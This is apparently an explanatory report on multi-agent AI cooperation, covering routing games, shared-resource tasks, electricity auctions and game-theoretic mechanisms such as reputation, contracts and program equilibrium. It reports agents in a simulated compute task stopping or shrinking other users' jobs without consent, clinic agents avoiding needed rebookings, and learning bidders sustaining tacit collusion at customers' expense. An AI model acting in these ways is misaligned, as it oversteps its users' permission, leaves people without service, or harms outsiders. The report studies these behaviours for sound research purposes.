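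Self-driving cars could also learn routes from experience. In the simulations in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025), learning cars often failed to find the best routes or needed long training, even in very simple cases. The researchers warn that training on real streets could disrupt traffic. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations in which learning cars replaced a third of the drivers, with goals ranging from altruistic to malicious. The effect on everyone else varied greatly with the cars' goal.

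### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also had 240 people play the two-road game in groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter trips. People averaged 62.0 minutes when they saw yesterday's travel times and 61.8 when they heard the tip and the warning. Choosing roads by coin toss would also give an average of 62.0 in a group this size. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes in the same two conditions.

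People differed more from one another than the agents did. Some people regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it, so the roads stayed nearly balanced. Of 100 GPT agents that received the warning, 98 followed the tip less than a tenth of the time.

The researchers then put another 240 people in mixed groups of 20, all of which heard the tip and the warning. The table gives average travel times in minutes.

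| AI agents in the group | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group | 61.3 | 61.9 | 71.0 |
| People | 61.3 | 57.2 | 43.5 |
| AI agents | 61.2 | 66.5 | 80.2 |

The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and people increasingly took it. People only needed to stay on a road that had been fast the day before, without knowing what the agents were doing. Their guesses about the share of AI agents averaged between 63% and 69% whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%.

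With ten agents, the group average looks almost perfect, but the agents' trips take nine minutes longer than the people's. In real commutes, people who let an agent choose their road would spend that extra time in traffic. They might then change agents or choose for themselves, which would bring back some variety. The experiment did not test this, because nobody could switch.

### Nine jobs and eight places

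In November 2026 the same team published a study of computing services, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish before a deadline and could send it to either of two simulated servers. Server A was down at first, then recovered and could take six jobs per round. Server B could always take two. The status report was two rounds old, so it still listed A as down after A had recovered.

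The agents first had to discover that A could recover. In one test, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 were not told this and never tried the recovery in 1,152 decisions. Adding a 69-word description of how A might recover made a large difference without changing the agents' incentives. In one version of the full task, Luna missed 61% of deadlines without the description and 7% with it.

A second problem appeared once the agents had proof that A was working. In a final round with nine unfinished jobs, Ezaki and colleagues showed every agent a record of a successful request to A. The servers could finish eight of the jobs if seven agents chose A and two chose B. That split is also an equilibrium, because an agent at A has a 6/7 chance of success, and if it moved to B it would be one of three agents competing for two places.

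Instead, four of the five models sent nearly every job to A. Six jobs got done, and B's two places stayed empty. Each agent at A had a 6/9 chance of success, but would have been certain to succeed if it alone had switched to B. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to B and completed 4.88 jobs on average. As on the two roads, an agent acting in its own interest would have chosen the emptier option.

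If nine identical agents cannot communicate and each independently chooses A with the same probability, they can complete at most 7.40 of eight possible jobs on average, which happens when that probability is about 74%. They can do better only if something distinguishes them from one another. The researchers therefore added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. Either all nine agents in a group got the same number or each got a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

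| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Both versions with numbers used the same set of prompts, and only the grouping differed. Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to A when group members shared a number and 158 when they did not. Since payoffs, instructions and overall choice rates barely changed, the gain in Sol and Gemini must have come from variety within the group. In an earlier test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 but usually did when it was higher. If all nine agents apply such a rule to the same number, they tend to make the same choice.

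Given only the numbers, Luna and Haiku made little or no use of them. Haiku did much better with an explicit rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and the rest to A. Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average, but Luna did not get the expected benefit. Crowding did no harm when only six jobs were left or when the agents had another round to try again, so a system with enough spare capacity or time can tolerate agents that all make the same choice.

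### One agent per user, or one agent for everyone

The agents in these two studies could not talk to each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) let agents exchange messages and gave them tools and longer tasks. It compared a single coordinator that served all the users with teams in which each agent served one user. The study covered 77 simulated scenarios and five models. The table shows results for two of the models on three of the four tasks. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row gives the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also finding a new slot for the displaced patient.

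| Task | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared compute budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code before a release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In the compute task, between four and 16 researchers each left an agent in charge of overnight jobs, and the shared budget was too small to run all the jobs in full. In one scenario the jobs needed 288 million tokens (the chunks of text by which AI companies meter usage), and the budget was 100 million. This looks like a social dilemma, in which each agent has an incentive to take as much as it can. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. However, runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

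Inaction was more damaging. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol's took some action during the run, but in teams of 16 only 10% and 25% did. Teams that could not send messages did even worse, reaching 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. They added a team lead with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. With this lead, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.

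Teams made a similar mistake when four users each wanted a code fix merged before a release. They merged the more valuable fix first in only 19% to 49% of pairs, compared with at least 97% for the coordinator. When the researchers told the agents the release manager's priorities and had a lead announce which fix to drop, the teams reached 97% of the best possible value.

Every slot at the clinic was full, so an agent could book an urgent patient only by moving a routine appointment. Many agents avoided this. Sonnet 5's agents often offered a waitlist or self-care advice, and Opus 5's often booked a later day. When the researchers told agents to insist on a same-day booking, act on information from relatives and finish booking before ending the call, average success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both rates are higher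 than the coordinators' (84.3% and 74.2%), but the researchers tested these instructions on teams, and a coordinator might benefit from them too.

The fourth task was a group order or booking in which one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid before receiving it. The researchers reran failed orders with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73% of Opus 5's failures, compared with 46% when they reran the orders unchanged. Putting a lead in charge of checkout made almost no difference.

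None of these remedies changed what any user stood to gain. That is evidence against self-interest as the main cause, because in a true social dilemma each agent would still gain by ignoring the lead. But the agents were compliant models that had not been told to put their users first, and the scenarios left room for compromise. If a researcher who badly needed the compute budget told an agent to disregard everyone else, the incentive problem might return.

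All the scenarios were simulated, but agents have begun to share such resources in practice. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that Anthropic's Claude Code would write more than 20% of public contributions on the code-hosting site GitHub by the end of 2026. They add that agents with different owners may have no team lead when they encounter each other.

### Cars that charge in the same cheap hour

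Electric cars can overload a local grid if they all charge when power is cheapest. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) simulates a German neighbourhood of 100 households, where demand normally peaks at about 143 kilowatts on winter evenings. Each car charges at 11 kilowatts, so 50 cars that start together add 550 kilowatts.

Hirth reviewed 38 earlier simulations, and 34 of them assumed that charging has no effect on electricity prices. Under that assumption, Hirth's own simulation found that price-responsive cars in half the households raised the neighbourhood's peak demand by 260%, even after allowing for the extra electricity that the cars use. But when millions of cars charge in a cheap hour, they raise the price in that hour, so it becomes cheaper for some of them to charge at another time. When Hirth included this effect, the peak rose by only 5%, or by about a quarter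 without the allowance for extra consumption.

The 5% figure comes from a computed equilibrium, which assumes that electricity retailers correctly predict how their customers' cars will respond. Hirth notes that anecdotal evidence suggests today's retailers do not. If tomorrow's prices are fixed before anyone accounts for the cars, every car can still charge in the same cheap hour, much as the agents in the two-road game all reacted to yesterday's travel times.

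Incentives are also part of the problem, because the national price does not include the strain on a neighbourhood's transformer. A driver who charges at a busy moment therefore passes some of the cost to the neighbours. This matters most where electric cars are concentrated. When only a quarter of local grids had so many cars, the peak in those grids rose by about three quarters, even with the price response. Hirth suggests these areas may need network charges that rise with local congestion, which would work like Pigou's toll.

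Hirth found six field studies on real grids, and five of them reported a new peak under at least one pricing scheme, although few households had electric cars at the time. Companies already offer contracts that let them control when a customer's car charges, such as Intelligent Octopus Go in the UK and Jedlix in the Netherlands and France. Hirth's simulated cars minimise their bills with perfect knowledge of future prices and do not learn, so the simulation results are weak evidence of how learning agents would behave.

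### Learning agents in power auctions

Power generators sell electricity in repeated auctions, often against the same few competitors. Each submits a price, and the grid operator buys the cheapest combination that the power lines can carry. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) trained reinforcement-learning agents to bid for four generators. They created 18 versions of the market that varied in demand, cost differences and line limits.

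Prices were generally only modestly above the competitive level when transmission lines had spare capacity, and much higher when they did not. Here too, high prices don't necessarily mean collusion. If a congested line keeps cheaper power out of an area, a generator in that area can charge more without colluding, which economists call market power.

To distinguish tacit collusion from market power, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou ran three tests on each of three of the more suspicious markets. They forced one agent to pursue immediate profit, to see whether the others would punish it. They retrained the agents with very little memory or very little weight on future profits. They also let the agents take turns making their most profitable bid, to see whether a short-term gain would lead to lower profits later. In two of the markets, all three tests were consistent with tacit collusion. In both,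 rivals cut their bids after the forced deviation and later raised them again. The third market showed no such pattern, so market power is the more likely explanation there.

Even in the first two markets, threats explain only part of the high prices. When the agents lost their memory and foresight, the punishments disappeared, but bids did not consistently fall. The training was also more favourable to coordination than a real market would be. The agents trained together for 100,000 auctions, more than 11 years at one per hour, and demand never changed. The training process could also draw on joint information about the market that competing firms would normally keep private. Testing the agents against unfamiliar rivals would show how much the result depends on this shared training. A similar test brought down most of the Q-learning sellers' high prices.

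Seredyński and Tsaousoglou report that market participants are increasingly experimenting with learning-based bidding, but their own results come entirely from simulations. Generators face a social dilemma in electricity auctions, and customers are better off when the generators fail to cooperate. In the simulations, spare transmission capacity kept markups modest even though nothing restricted what the bidding agents could learn. Building more lines where the grid is congested might therefore protect customers better than rules for the agents would.

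## Which rules and institutions make cooperation pay?

Two self-interested strangers who play a Prisoner's Dilemma once have no reason to cooperate. A cooperation mechanism adds something to the game that gives them one. In the postal swap, for example, each agent gets 3 if both send their items and 1 if both keep them. If only one sends, the sender gets 0 and the other agent gets 4. Repetition, reputation, mediation, contracts and disarmament can each make cooperation worthwhile in a game like this, but each requires someone to build or enforce something different first.

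### Repetition

Suppose the two agents may swap items many times, and after each swap there is a probability δ that another will follow. Both use a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. If nobody defects, each agent expects a total of

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. A one-in-three chance of meeting again is therefore enough to sustain cooperation. The threat of permanent defection is also credible, because the best response to an agent that always defects is to defect too.

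The discount factor, δ, can also stand for patience, meaning how much a player values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. In general, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection.

The agents will cooperate only if they don't know which swap will be the last. If they know it will be the tenth, both will defect in that swap whatever happened before. Nothing they do in the ninth can then affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier swap. Wolitzky's *Lecture 19* (2022), from a course at MIT, proves that no fixed number of rounds produces cooperation in this game.

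Grim trigger also ends cooperation for good after a single lost parcel. Tit for tat is gentler. It starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, and it became famous for its success in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. But Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that its threat is not always credible. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other. The victim would get 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on by retaliating, and 3 in every round by forgiving. If δ is above 1/3, forgiving is better, so a rational victim would not carry out the threat.

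Repetition makes cooperation possible, but agents still have to settle on it, because it is only one of many equilibria in a repeated game. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any combination of payoffs possible in the game, provided each player gets more than it could guarantee itself if the others did their worst. In the swap, an agent can guarantee itself 1. Suppose one agent always sends its item and the other sends only every other round. The first averages 1.5 per round and the second 3.5. When each threatens to defect permanently if the other deviates, this arrangement is an equilibrium once δ reaches about 0.77. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, for any δ.

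Punishment also weakens when partners are slow to learn of a defection. Suppose a defector meets a new partner each round, and partners learn what it did only after n rounds. It earns 4 per round for n rounds and 1 per round after that, so cooperation requires δⁿ ≥ 1/3. The threshold for δ rises from 0.33 when n is 1 to 0.80 when n is 5 and 0.90 when n is 10.

Moon and Conitzer, in *Maximal Cooperation in Repeated Games on Social Networks*, studied such delays when players hear of a defection through their contacts. Their algorithm finds the largest group of players who can keep cooperating forever. In random networks, this group dropped abruptly from everyone to no one as cooperation became less valuable or players less patient. A plausible reason is that each player cooperates partly because others would punish it for defecting, so when one drops out, its neighbours have less to fear and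 may drop out too. The experiments compared networks under slightly different conditions and did not follow one network as it collapsed. Even so, the manager of a cooperative market might get no warning before a small change, such as faster turnover of agents, made cooperation collapse.

Repetition helps agents cooperate when they deal with the same few partners indefinitely and can see what those partners did, as with generators that compete in a power auction every hour. It does little in one-time deals, such as buying a bike.

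### Reputation

When partners keep changing, someone other than the victim has to punish a cheat. In theory, even a population of anonymous agents can do this. Each agent cooperates until it meets a defector and then defects against everyone, so one defection spreads through the population and eventually hurts the agent that started it. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the field, Wolitzky (2022) doubts that real communities can rely on this. If a few members might be irrational, the community needs to single out individual offenders, which takes much more information.

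Records of past behavior can help agents decide whom to cooperate with, but a list of actions is not enough. Suppose an agent with a clean record meets a known cheat. It should defect to protect itself and to punish the cheat. But that defection goes on the agent's own record, and its next partner cannot tell it from cheating.

Let L be the future loss an agent suffers from one more defection on its record. When it meets a cooperative partner, defecting would raise its payoff by 1 (from 3 to 4), so it cooperates only if L is at least 1. When it meets a partner that will defect, cooperating would lower its payoff by 1 (from 1 to 0), so it punishes the partner by defecting only if L is at most 1. The agent will do both only if L is exactly 1, which makes it indifferent between cooperating and defecting in each case. Any error in the records or in an agent's estimate of the future could upset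 this balance.

The two numbers are the game's greed and fear, which are equal here. Wolitzky reports that when greed exceeds fear, no value of L works, and constant defection is the only equilibrium in which every player strictly prefers its own choice. When fear exceeds greed, cooperation is possible but can break down if players sometimes make mistakes.

The problem disappears if the record also shows whom an agent defected against. Every agent starts with a good name and loses it only by defecting against a partner with a good name, so an agent that punishes a cheat keeps its own. Agents cooperate if both have good names and defect otherwise. A cheat now gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, so the threshold is 1/3 again.

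Agents need less information to sustain cooperation if they can refuse to deal with each other. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate has no reason to refuse, so nobody can mistake a refusal for an attempt to exploit someone. A simple list of past actions can be enough. This is one reason a marketplace, where buyers can avoid a bad seller, is easier to govern than a road or a power line that everyone has to share.

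Someone also has to keep the records accurate. At medieval trade fairs, merchants often sold goods for promissory notes payable at the next fair. Before accepting a note, a merchant could ask a private judge whether the buyer had left earlier notes unpaid. The system depended on a judge who would not take a bribe to delete an entry. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) analyses games in which players can erase entries themselves. If players stay in the game long enough and have a dominant action, such as defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they choose it almost all the time in every equilibrium.

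Fear of retaliation can distort ratings even when nobody deletes any. Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other, and there is strong evidence from 2006 and 2007 that sellers answered bad ratings with bad ratings. Cheated buyers therefore had reason to stay silent. In 2008 eBay changed its system so that only sellers receive ratings.

### Names that last

Reputation does little to discourage cheating if an agent can rejoin under a new name for free. Such an agent can cheat in every deal and earn 4 each time, while honest agents earn 3.

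One remedy is to require each newcomer to cooperate in its first deal while its established partner defects. An agent that cheats and changes its name then gains 1 now but gets 0 instead of 3 in its next deal, so cheating brings no net gain if δ is at least 1/3. But honest newcomers also lose 3. Wolitzky cites a proof by Friedman and Resnick that if players occasionally make mistakes, free new names limit how well such a community can do, no matter how patient its members are.

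This is a bigger problem for AI agents than for people, because their owners can copy, delete and restart them in seconds. It is also unclear what an agent's name should refer to. A model's name covers copies that work for thousands of unrelated principals, so one dishonest user could ruin the reputation of all the others. The name of a single running copy disappears when its owner shuts it down. A record attached to the principal seems the most useful, because the principal gains from cheating and is harder to replace.

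To keep such records, a market would need a registry that checks who the principals are, and a way for each agent to prove which principal it represents. Principals might still hide behind shell companies, so registration would have to cost enough to discourage them from creating new identities. The registry would also reduce privacy, since competitors could follow each other's agents from deal to deal.

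Shared systems need records of individual behaviour too. If a large group sees only a total, such as the price in a market or the level of pollution in a river, its members can't distinguish one member's effect from random variation. Wolitzky surveys results showing that players then act almost as if there were no future, unless they are extremely patient. Electric car owners therefore have little reason to limit their charging if a neighbourhood transformer measures only total load, but a meter in each house could give them one.

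### Mediation

A mediator is a third party that can act for the players. In the swap, each agent may hand its item to a mediator with a published rule. If both delegate, the mediator sends both items. If only one does, the mediator defects on that agent's behalf by keeping its item for it. The table gives the row agent's payoff first.

| | Delegate | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
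| **Cooperate** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent delegates, an agent gets 3 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so both agents delegating is an equilibrium. Delegating is also safe, because if the other agent does not delegate, delegating gives exactly the same payoff as defecting. Two agents that both defect have no reason to change, but either could switch to delegating without losing anything, because a lone delegator also gets 1.

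The mediator must be able to carry out the action itself. If it only recommended sending the items, each agent would still do better by keeping its own. All the agents must also trust the mediator to follow its rule, and a mediator that everyone accepts is harder to find when there are more players. A navigation service is a natural mediator on the roads, because drivers who let it choose their route have in effect already delegated to it. Banks and exchanges could play a similar role, because they hold assets for both sides of a trade.

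### Contracts

Suppose instead that both agents sign a contract under which a lone defector pays 2 to the agent that cooperated.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now a dominant strategy, because it gives 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 1 against a defector. Any payment above 1 would be enough, and neither agent pays if both cooperate. The contract works like a toll on a congested road, except that the money goes to the harmed party.

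Both sides have to agree before the contract takes effect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, cite a proof that players who can only promise payments unilaterally will not reach cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They also note that contracts fail when the parties cannot pay each other in anything they both value.

A contract also needs an enforcer that can find out what happened. If the enforcer catches a lone defector with probability q, the payment must be larger than 1/q to deter defection. When q is 1/4, the payment must be more than 4, which is everything the defector got from the swap, so the defector may not have enough money to pay it.

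Better detection costs money too. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes this trade-off for contracts between AI providers and their customers. A provider might secretly answer a request with a cheaper model than the customer wants. One remedy is to pay by quality, but judging quality is expensive. In a calculation based on the outputs of three OpenAI models, the best contract had the customer inspect only short answers, paying $0.47 for each one that passed and $0.03 for every long answer. This left the customer 14% better off than the next best option, which was to pay according to length alone.

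A platform where AI agents trade can often observe deliveries and hold deposits, so it could enforce small contracts cheaply. Agents that meet on a road or in an unregulated market would need a court or some equivalent, and each agent would need a principal whom the court could hold liable.

### Disarmament

For games that will be played only once, such as a nuclear war, Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that players take turns verifiably giving up options beforehand. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) works out when this leads to cooperation.

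In the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, agents cannot reach cooperation if they can only give up whole options. Once one agent has given up defecting, the other would rather keep that option and defect for a payoff of 4. The first agent can foresee this, so it never gives up defecting.

Disarmament can succeed if both players have an additional option that hurts them both, which Deng and Conitzer call Painful. The table gives only the row player's payoffs, because the column player's are the same with the roles reversed.

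| Row player's choice | If the column player cooperates | If the column player defects | If the column player chooses Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Painful** | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Neither player would normally choose Painful in this game, because Defect is better whatever the other player does. But if the row player gives up Defect and the column player then defects, the row player's best response is Painful, and each gets 0.5. The column player therefore gives up Defect as well. Cooperating is then the dominant strategy for both, and each gets 3. The row player can safely give up Defect first because it can still retaliate with Painful.

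The plain game also has a solution if players can disarm gradually. Each player limits how likely it is to defect, instead of giving up Defect altogether. If one player defects with probability p and the other with probability q, the first gets 3 + p − 3q on average. Lowering one's own limit by 0.1 reduces one's own payoff by 0.1 and raises the other player's by 0.3, so both gain if they take turns. But nobody has a reason to take the last step. Nobody then has a reason to take the step before it, and so on back to the start, as in a repeated game with a known last round.

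Deng and Conitzer remove the known ending by making the number of steps random. After each step, the players draw lots to decide whether to stop disarming and play the game. If the chance of stopping is 10% each time and each player halves its limit at every turn, neither gains by breaking off early, and their expected payoffs are about 2.4 and 2.8 instead of 1 each. The procedure fails if the chance of stopping is more than two in three or if the steps are too large. With a 10% chance of stopping, a player cannot cut its limit below about 37% of its previous value in one step, because the other would then do better to stop and exploit it.

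The difficulty of planning such a process depends on what players can give up. If they can only remove whole options, deciding whether they can reach a given outcome is NP-complete even with only three rounds of disarmament, so no known method stays fast as the game grows. If they can limit their options gradually, disarmament can secure any feasible payoffs that give both players more than each can guarantee itself, as Deng and Conitzer proved in a kind of folk theorem. They also gave an efficient algorithm that comes close to the desired result in a reasonable number of rounds.

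*Disarmament Games With Resource* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) extends the idea to players that give up resources, such as weapons or patents, instead of strategies. If players can give up fractions of a resource, they can again get close to any desirable outcome in a manageable number of rounds. Determining whether a given number of rounds is enough remains NP-complete.

Software could follow limits on probabilities exactly, although such limits sound artificial for people. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two developers taking turns to commit lines of code that rule out certain behaviour. Each would need proof that the other's agent is running that code and that nobody will restore the old version from a backup. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers a weaker requirement, that when players promise not to take certain actions, others can detect a breach by observing the game. This is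 easier to arrange, but detection comes too late if a single breach is catastrophic.

### A test with language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts in experiments with language models. They first proved that if a game has an equilibrium that is worse for every player than some other outcome, mediation or contracts can make the better outcome an equilibrium. Repetition can do the same if another round is likely enough, as can reputation with complete histories under the same condition. The proofs all use the idea behind grim trigger, in which everyone follows the plan for the better outcome and switches to the worse equilibrium if anyone deviates. The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria under any of the four mechanisms, such as one in which everyone defects and rejects whatever is on offer.

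The models played four social dilemmas. The first was a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 in place of 3, 0, 4 and 1, and the second was a short Traveler's Dilemma with claims from $2 to $5. In the third, a public goods game, three players decided whether to contribute to a pool that grew by half and was then split equally. In the fourth, a trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided whether to share the returns.

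The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each to maximise its own points and matched them in every combination. Under repetition and reputation, agents saw the last three rounds, and the chance of another round was 80%. One version of reputation showed agents only their partner's past rounds, while the other also showed the past rounds of their partner's earlier partners, and so on. Under mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, the group voted, and each agent then decided whether to use the winning proposal. Altogether the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

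The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The figures for single games are the reported payoffs, rescaled in the same way.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | All four | All four, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
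| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's rounds only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, longer histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost all the time, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about a fifth of the time.

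Contracts and mediation worked best partly because the group needed only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator. A single refusal can stop a mediator from cooperating for the others, which may explain the low score in the three-player game.

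Reputation produced much less cooperation than the theorem allows, and longer histories reduced it further, even though they contain the information an agent needs to tell punishment from cheating. With reputation, the models wrote about being unsure of others' intentions more often than under any other mechanism. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. Reputation also worked better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. These agents evidently did not use the records as the equilibrium requires, so better records alone may not produce cooperation among such models.

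The last column of the table shows the results of a simulated selection process. The six players started with equal shares of a population. In each of 1,000 steps, those with above-average payoffs gained share, as they might if users kept switching to the agents that earned more for them. Without a mechanism, cooperative players such as GPT-4o died out, and the average payoff fell to nearly 0. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to almost 1. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started as the second-best player but finished second from last, because it had done well against opponents that later disappeared.

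This is encouraging, because competition between selfish agents might have destroyed cooperation. But the selection process included only six ready-made players, none of which could develop a new strategy. A firm that trained an agent to exploit the others might do better than any of them, and Tewolde and colleagues leave that for future work. The simulation also enforced every contract perfectly and at no cost, and no agent could change its name. The scores therefore show how well the models use each mechanism once it exists, but not how hard the mechanism would be to set up.

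### Can a cartel use the same mechanisms?

All the calculations above also apply to two sellers that cooperate by keeping prices high. Wolitzky names collusion between a few firms as a standard application of repeated games, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their findings could help agents collude at other people's expense.

The objection is weaker against mechanisms that depend on an outside institution, because the institution can refuse to support harmful agreements. Courts do not enforce a contract in which a seller promises to compensate a rival for undercutting it. A mediator that sets prices for competing sellers looks like the shared rent-setting software that the US Justice Department has challenged. These institutions can still support agreements that do not harm outsiders, such as depositors' promise not to start a bank run. This safeguard would weaken if software could enforce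 secret payments between agents without a court.

Repetition is harder to control because it needs no institution. Pricing algorithms can keep prices high just by monitoring each other's prices. A regulator can try to raise the threshold for δ so far that sellers can't meet it. If a seller that cut its price received a reward of 2 in addition to its payoff of 4, sellers would need a δ of at least 3/5 instead of 1/3 to keep prices high. Competition authorities already offer something similar when they grant leniency to the first cartel member that confesses.

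It would also help if rivals took longer to notice a price cut. If they needed five rounds instead of one, the threshold would rise to 0.80. But a price cut attracts customers only if they can see it, and a rival's agent can easily pose as a customer.

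## Can agents that read each other's code cooperate?

A contract needs an outside enforcer, and repeated interaction helps only agents that expect to meet again. Software agents may be able to cooperate without either, because each can inspect the other's code before acting.

In Conitzer and Oesterheld's example, two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to give away. Both value action on global warming at 2 units per dollar, whoever pays for it. Fund 1 values clean streets in Town 1 at 3 units per dollar, and Fund 2 values clean streets in Town 2 at the same rate. Neither places any value on clean streets in the other's town. The table gives the results in thousands of units, with Fund 1 first.

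| | Fund 2 gives to climate | Fund 2 gives to its town |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund 1 gives to climate** | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| **Fund 1 gives to its town** | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

Each fund gets 10,000 units more by giving to its own town, whatever the other fund does. Both therefore give to their own towns' street cleaning, and each ends up with 30,000 units instead of the 40,000 it would get if neither did.

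Now suppose that AI systems manage the funds and that their code is public, perhaps because donors demand it. Conitzer and Oesterheld analyse this as a program game, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code and then picks an action for its player. The players are still the people behind the funds, so ordinary game theory applies to their choice of program. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no player gains by submitting a different program.

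### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee described it in 1984, and J. V. Howard, Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz each presented it later. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains that the program doesn't need to be given a copy of its own code, because programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own text.

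With the payoffs of the postal swap, two players who both submit the copy-checking program get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the first player gets at most 1, so neither wants to change, even though they play only once. Switching to defection doesn't change the other player's action in the ordinary game, but here it requires submitting different code, which makes the other program defect too.

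Programs of this kind can also support unequal deals. Oesterheld gives an example in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan (2026). One program always cooperates, the other cooperates 60% of the time, and each defects if the other's code is not what they agreed. The first player then averages 1.8 and the second 3.4, both more than the 1 each would get from mutual defection. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because nobody can get more than 1 against a program that always defects. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach.

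The larger problem is that one extra space breaks the arrangement. Oesterheld points out that "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate" mean the same thing, but two programs that word the rule in these different ways would defect against each other. The fund managers could agree on the exact text beforehand, but each fund's program probably needs different code for its own causes. A list of approved programs would help only with programs the managers already know about.

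### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposed a more robust program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

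When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate, though the reason is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so the requirement seems circular. Both find a proof because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

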